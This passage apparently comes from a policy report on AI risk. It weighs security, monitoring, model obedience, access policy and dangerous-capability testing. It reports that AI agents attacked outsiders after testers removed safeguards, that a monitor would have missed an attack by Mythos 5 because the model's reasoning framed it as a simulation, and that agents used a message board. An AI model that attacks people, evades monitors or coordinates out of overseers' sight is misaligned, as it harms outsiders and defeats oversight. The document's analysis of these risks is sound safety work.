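| Slowing the leading companies | Gives defenders time, unless less careful rivals catch up | Gives researchers time to fix flaws |

Ordinary security is the most reliable defense against both risks, because once a flaw is fixed, neither a criminal nor an AI agent can exploit it. The maintainer who rejected Mythos 5's code didn't need to know whether a person or a machine had written it. Monitoring is less reliable. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed an earlier Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the attack as a simulation.

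Obedience and independent judgement are harder to reconcile. Amodei's obedient drone army would never turn on its commander, but it would follow unlawful orders. Drones that could refuse would be a check on the commander, but their judgement could be wrong. Refusing to act may be a partial answer, since the agents that refused to attack Hugging Face protected outsiders without gaining any new power. Developers could train models to stop and ask in such cases, while ensuring that people can still correct them or switch them off.

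Policies on access to AI involve a similar conflict. Wide access limits the power of any one company, but Ball warns that decentralisation doesn't solve every problem, since some risks don't start with malicious people. Restricting access makes a faulty model easier to withdraw, but outsiders can then investigate only if its maker lets them. For example, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July, although its agents had first used the message board in May.

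Testing for misuse can cause loss of control, as it did in both July cases. Testers removed safeguards to find out what the models could do, and the models then attacked outsiders. Without such tests, governments would know less about what a criminal could do with a similar open-weight model. The UK institute still runs these tests, but its staff must now justify any internet access. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test.
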